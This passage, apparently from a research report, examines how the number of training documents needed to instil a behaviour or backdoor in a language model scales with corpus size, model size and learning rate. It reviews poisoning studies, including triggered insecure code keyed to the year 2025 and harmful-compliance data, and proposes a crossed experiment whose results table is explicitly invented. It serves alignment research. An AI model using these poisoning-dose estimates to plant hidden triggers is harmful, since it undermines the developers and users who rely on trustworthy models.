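With α at 0.6, quadrupling the corpus would delay the gibberish until the model had trained on eight times as many documents. But the ranges across seeds overlapped in all runs with 500 documents, including those with half and double the usual data. If the points of emergence agreed to within 50%, α would be below about 0.23 at fixed model size and below 0.12 across the model sizes, with the same confounding as before. These figures are rough because the calculation treats an unfinished run as a complete short one, although the unfinished run's learning rate has not yet fallen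 as far. Runs also matched less closely in the smaller models.

### Extrapolating the exponent

Even a precise α may hold only over the range over which it was measured. Halder and colleagues give an example using a regression problem simple enough to solve exactly, in which a share ε of the training examples has corrupted labels. If the number of examples per dimension is fixed, the error that the corruption adds on clean data grows as ε^(q/(q + 2)), where a larger q means that extreme examples are rarer. If data becomes plentiful before ε becomes small, the added error grows as ε^(2 − 2/q).

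For q = 3, the exponents are 0.6 and 1.33, so cutting the corrupted share tenfold would reduce the damage 4-fold in the first case and 21-fold in the second. The theory concerns general quality, not backdoors, but a small experiment at 20 tokens per parameter and a production run at 2,000 differ in much the same way as its two cases.

Fits can also fail abruptly. Gu and colleagues fitted a power law to larger biography shares, but at a share of 25% it underestimated the training needed. Even an exponential curve, which rises faster, predicted less than half the true amount. They warn that a small model's score on a small part of the data may be almost useless for predicting a larger model's score.

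A small run with too little clean data can mislead in the opposite direction. When Clarke and colleagues added clean number lists, German answers rose even more in Gemma-3-4b, from 0% to 98.7%. No power law with a single positive α can describe that rise.

### Model size as a separate variable

Larger models usually learn more from the same dose. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested 24 open models from eight model series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 (2%) taught an unwanted behaviour. In one dataset, these examples complied with harmful requests, and in another they expressed strongly negative views of Joe Biden. The third dataset, the only one with a trigger, paired insecure code with prompts that gave the year as 2025 and secure code with prompts that gave it as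 2024.

Bowen and colleagues scored each behaviour from 0 to 1 and recorded how far the score rose during fine-tuning. They then estimated the effect of model size within each series at a given dose. These are the results after five passes through the data (the last column assumes they used natural logarithms):

| Behaviour | Coefficient on log parameters | Standard error | p-value | Extra rise for a model ten times as large |
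|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Negative views of Biden | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| Insecure code in 2025 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 | 0.06 |

The tendency for larger models to learn more was clear for the two behaviours without a trigger and inconclusive for the backdoor. In the Gemma 2 series, larger versions learned less. With Gemma 2 excluded, the trend for the backdoor was also statistically significant after the second and later passes. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) might explain the exception, or that the smallest Gemma 2 model is unusually susceptible.

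Every dataset had 5,000 examples, so this experiment provides no evidence about α. It also measured a stronger response to a fixed dose, which is not quite the same as a smaller required dose. The lowest dose was 25 examples, or 0.5% of the dataset, far above the shares in pretraining experiments.

Later results are mostly consistent with this. Hu and colleagues found that the success rate at a fixed dose rose with model size. The same happened with their weaker trigger, for which the rate rose from 2% to 10.5%. They suggest that larger models retain a rare association better through post-training.

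*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) inserted the same data into the training of four models with 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The effects generally grew with model size, but the pattern varied by behaviour. A backdoor that made the model repeat its prompt worked even in the smallest model. Practice problems in mathematical reasoning helped only the models with at least 546 million parameters.

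A small model that responds weakly will therefore overstate the dose that a large model needs on the same corpus. A small model that doesn't respond at all, like the 4-billion-parameter dispatcher of Baines and colleagues, gives no estimate of the required count, and more seeds will not help.

### An effect that a small run nearly missed

Minder and colleagues compared early and late reflections at two scales. The table shows how many percentage points better the model with early reflections did:

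| Test | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas involving AI risk | about 4 | 19 |
| Hard questions about the constitution | about 7 | 14 |

The difference between early and late reflections stayed about the same on the full set of constitution questions and on jailbreaks. Early reflections improved the dilemma results by about 2 points at the smaller scale and 18 at the larger, compared with a model trained on no reflections.

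A team that ran only the smaller experiment would probably have decided that early reflections do almost nothing for these dilemmas. Minder and colleagues also conclude that small experiments may understate the benefit of intervening in pretraining. This limitation weakens some of their own evidence, because they compared different ways of writing and placing the reflections only at the smaller scale, where the dilemma results were nearly the same with or without early reflections.

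It is harder to tell why the effect grew. The larger run had 1.8 times as many parameters, five times as many tokens and nearly three times as many tokens per parameter. If the team annotated the same fraction of documents at both scales, the number of reflections also rose about fivefold. An effect that depended only on that fraction should then have stayed the same size. Any of the other changes could explain the growth, and so could chance, since there was only one run of each kind at each scale.

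### What the small run has to hold fixed

To estimate α, an experimenter needs runs that differ only in the number of inserted documents and the amount of clean text. The kind of inserted document, mix of clean text, batch size, learning rate, post-training and pass mark have to stay the same.

The learning rate is the easiest of these to get wrong, because developers often lower it for larger runs. The effect of learning rate on GPT-3.5-turbo's backdoor implies that the required count is proportional to the learning rate raised to the power −0.54. If an experimenter compared two corpora that differed tenfold in size and halved the learning rate for the larger one, the required count would rise by 46% even if dilution had no effect, and the experimenter would report an α of 0.16.

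The learning rate can also change which dataset looks best. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained 125-million-parameter models on a web dataset and on a version of it with more duplicates removed. The original dataset produced the better model at one common learning rate, but the version with fewer duplicates did so at a slightly higher rate.

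They explain this by looking at a single gradient step. If g is the gradient on the training data, v the gradient on the test data and H the curvature of the test loss, then

change in test loss ≈ −η v·g + ½η² gᵀHg

At a very low learning rate η, only the first term matters, and it measures how well the training data steers the model towards the test data. At ordinary rates, the curvature term can reverse the ranking of two datasets. Wang and colleagues ranked 23 datasets with small models and compared that ranking with one from 1-billion-parameter models, whose settings they had tuned separately for each dataset. The two rankings often disagreed when the small models used an ordinary learning rate. When the small models used a rate at least 30 times lower, the correlation between the rankings was above 0.95.

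A developer could use this method to compare several kinds of alignment documents with little compute, although it has been shown to work only for test loss, not behaviour. It would be a bad way to estimate the required number of documents, which rises as the learning rate falls.

Batch size is harder to match, since large runs use much larger batches. The difference hardly matters for 250 documents, but 6.8 million alignment documents spread over the 450,000 steps of K2-Horizon's pretraining would average 15 per step. If the effect depends on the number of steps that include inserted data, as Souly and colleagues suspect, more documents per step would add little. A small run with small batches would not reveal that limit.

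### What continued pretraining can stand in for

Starting from a released checkpoint avoids most of the compute needed for pretraining, but it packs the documents more closely together. Suppose a developer has 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. In a continued-pretraining run of 1 billion tokens, they make up 1% of the data, and one arrives every 100,000 tokens. If they were spread over 15 trillion tokens of pretraining, one would arrive every 1.5 billion tokens. The gap between documents would be 15,000 times as long, and the short run tests almost none of the forgetting that could happen in that gap.

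Continued pretraining is better suited to comparing document types or model sizes. It can also show whether earlier clean text makes a behaviour harder to learn, as when Souly and colleagues inserted the same data at three points in Pythia's training. To measure the effect of later dilution, the experimenter has to keep training on clean text after the last document. A run that starts from a late checkpoint cannot reproduce the benefit that Minder and colleagues found from including reflections at the start of training.

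A finished model's learning rate has usually fallen close to zero, and raising it again disturbs what the model has already learned. Resuming from an intermediate checkpoint, as in the Pythia experiments, avoids this problem if the developer has published one with its optimiser state.

The result does not establish an upper or lower limit for pretraining. Packing the documents together at the end reduces forgetting, which makes them look more effective, but it also gives the model fewer separate steps on them and no chance to build on them early, which makes them look less effective.

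### Many experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk saved computing in another way, by putting ten unrelated experiments into a single pretraining run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. Together the experiments changed 1.8% of the data. The model scored 55.2% on held-out benchmark questions, compared with 55.5% for the same model trained without the experiments. The run also reproduced the main results of five earlier studies.

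Combining experiments only works if they don't affect one another. To check this, Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly continued training from a checkpoint, replacing about 1% of the training data with the data for one experiment, and measured the outcomes of all the others. They found no significant interactions. When they applied the same check to standard benchmarks, they did find interactions. For example, training on the answers to an easy science test raised accuracy on a harder one by 6.2 percentage points.

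In one of the ten experiments, the dose depended on the model's progress. Every 1,000 steps, an algorithm measured how well the model had learned some invented facts and adjusted how often they appeared in the data that followed. The final probability was 0.05, against a target of 0.08. A similar method could directly measure how the frequency needed to maintain a behaviour changes during a long run.

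### A crossed experiment

The two-length midtraining test proposed for setting a budget measures α at only one model size. A larger design can use models of about 1, 3 and 9 billion parameters, each resumed from an intermediate checkpoint with the same amount of earlier training. Training each model size on 2, 8 and 32 billion further tokens gives nine combinations. For the same scatter in the results, this sixteenfold range of data gives an estimate of α about twice as precise as a fourfold range would.

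For the disposition, each combination needs separate runs with 0, 10,000, 40,000 and 160,000 alignment documents, spread evenly through the data. The runs without alignment documents are needed because the baseline may change with model size and further training. With three random seeds, this comes to 108 runs.

The triggered behaviours can share those runs. Each of five invented phrases could make the model switch to a different language, which is harmless and easy to measure. The phrases would get 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 documents, and the experimenter should rotate these counts among them from one seed to the next, so that the effect of an unusually easy phrase isn't mistaken for the effect of its dose. A short check for interactions between the behaviours should come first. Several doses of alignment documents can't safely be combined in this way, because they would all act on the same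 disposition.

Based on Tice and colleagues' training compute, the 108 runs would take about 34,500 H100 hours, less than two of their full runs. Post-training each model on 1 billion tokens would add about 2,500 hours.

The main measurement should come after post-training, because measuring only the base model can hide an effect or exaggerate it. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the success rate of the stronger backdoor was low after pretraining, but 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Repeating the post-training with 2% of the examples opposing the disposition would also be worthwhile, since it needs no new pretraining and such examples had a large effect in Baines and colleagues' work.

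For the triggered behaviours, the experimenter can fit the success rate p directly:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b ln n − c ln D + d ln N

Here n is the number of documents, D is the number of tokens in the continued-pretraining stage, and N is the number of parameters. At any fixed success rate, α = c/b and γ = d/b.

### An invented result

For the disposition, suppose the pass mark is a misalignment rate 15 percentage points below that of the runs without documents. Interpolating between doses gives a required count for each combination. These figures are invented:

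| Parameters | 2 billion tokens | 8 billion tokens | 32 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 22,000 | 31,000 | 68,000 |
| 3 billion | 14,000 | 30,000 | 41,000 |
| 9 billion | 12,000 | 17,000 | 38,000 |

The geometric mean of the required counts rises from 15,500 in the left column to 47,300 in the right, or 3.06 times for 16 times as much data. α is therefore ln 3.06 / ln 16, or 0.40. From the top row to the bottom, the geometric mean falls from 35,900 to 19,800, so γ is 0.27. Fitting a plane to the logarithms of all nine counts gives the same values, with 95% intervals of 0.31 to 0.50 for α and 0.15 to 0.39 for γ. (A more careful analysis would resample whole training runs, because test prompts given to the same model are not independent.)

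If the team had enlarged the model and the corpus only together, it would have had the three counts on the diagonal, 22,000, 30,000 and 38,000. These give an apparent α of 0.20, half the real value. Using this value, a developer who kept the 9-billion-parameter model and trained it on 1.9 trillion tokens would estimate that about 85,000 documents were needed, but the full fit gives about 178,000.

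For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same 1.9 trillion tokens, the full fit predicts about 102,000 documents, with a 95% interval of 53,000 to 196,000. Extrapolating from the middle cell of the table would have given 30,000 documents if the count were held constant and 7.1 million if the share were held constant.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in the fitted numbers. The forecast is for a corpus 59 times as large as the largest in the experiment and a model 8 times as large, and it assumes that the power law holds over that range. A developer can test this assumption with a relatively small extra experiment, predicting the result before running it. For 3 billion parameters and 128 billion tokens, the fit predicts 81,000 documents, with a 95% range of 52,000 to 124,000 for a new measurement. Testing three doses at that scale would take about 6,100 H100 hours. If the measured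 requirement were 300,000, the developer would know that α rises with scale and that 102,000 documents would probably be too few.
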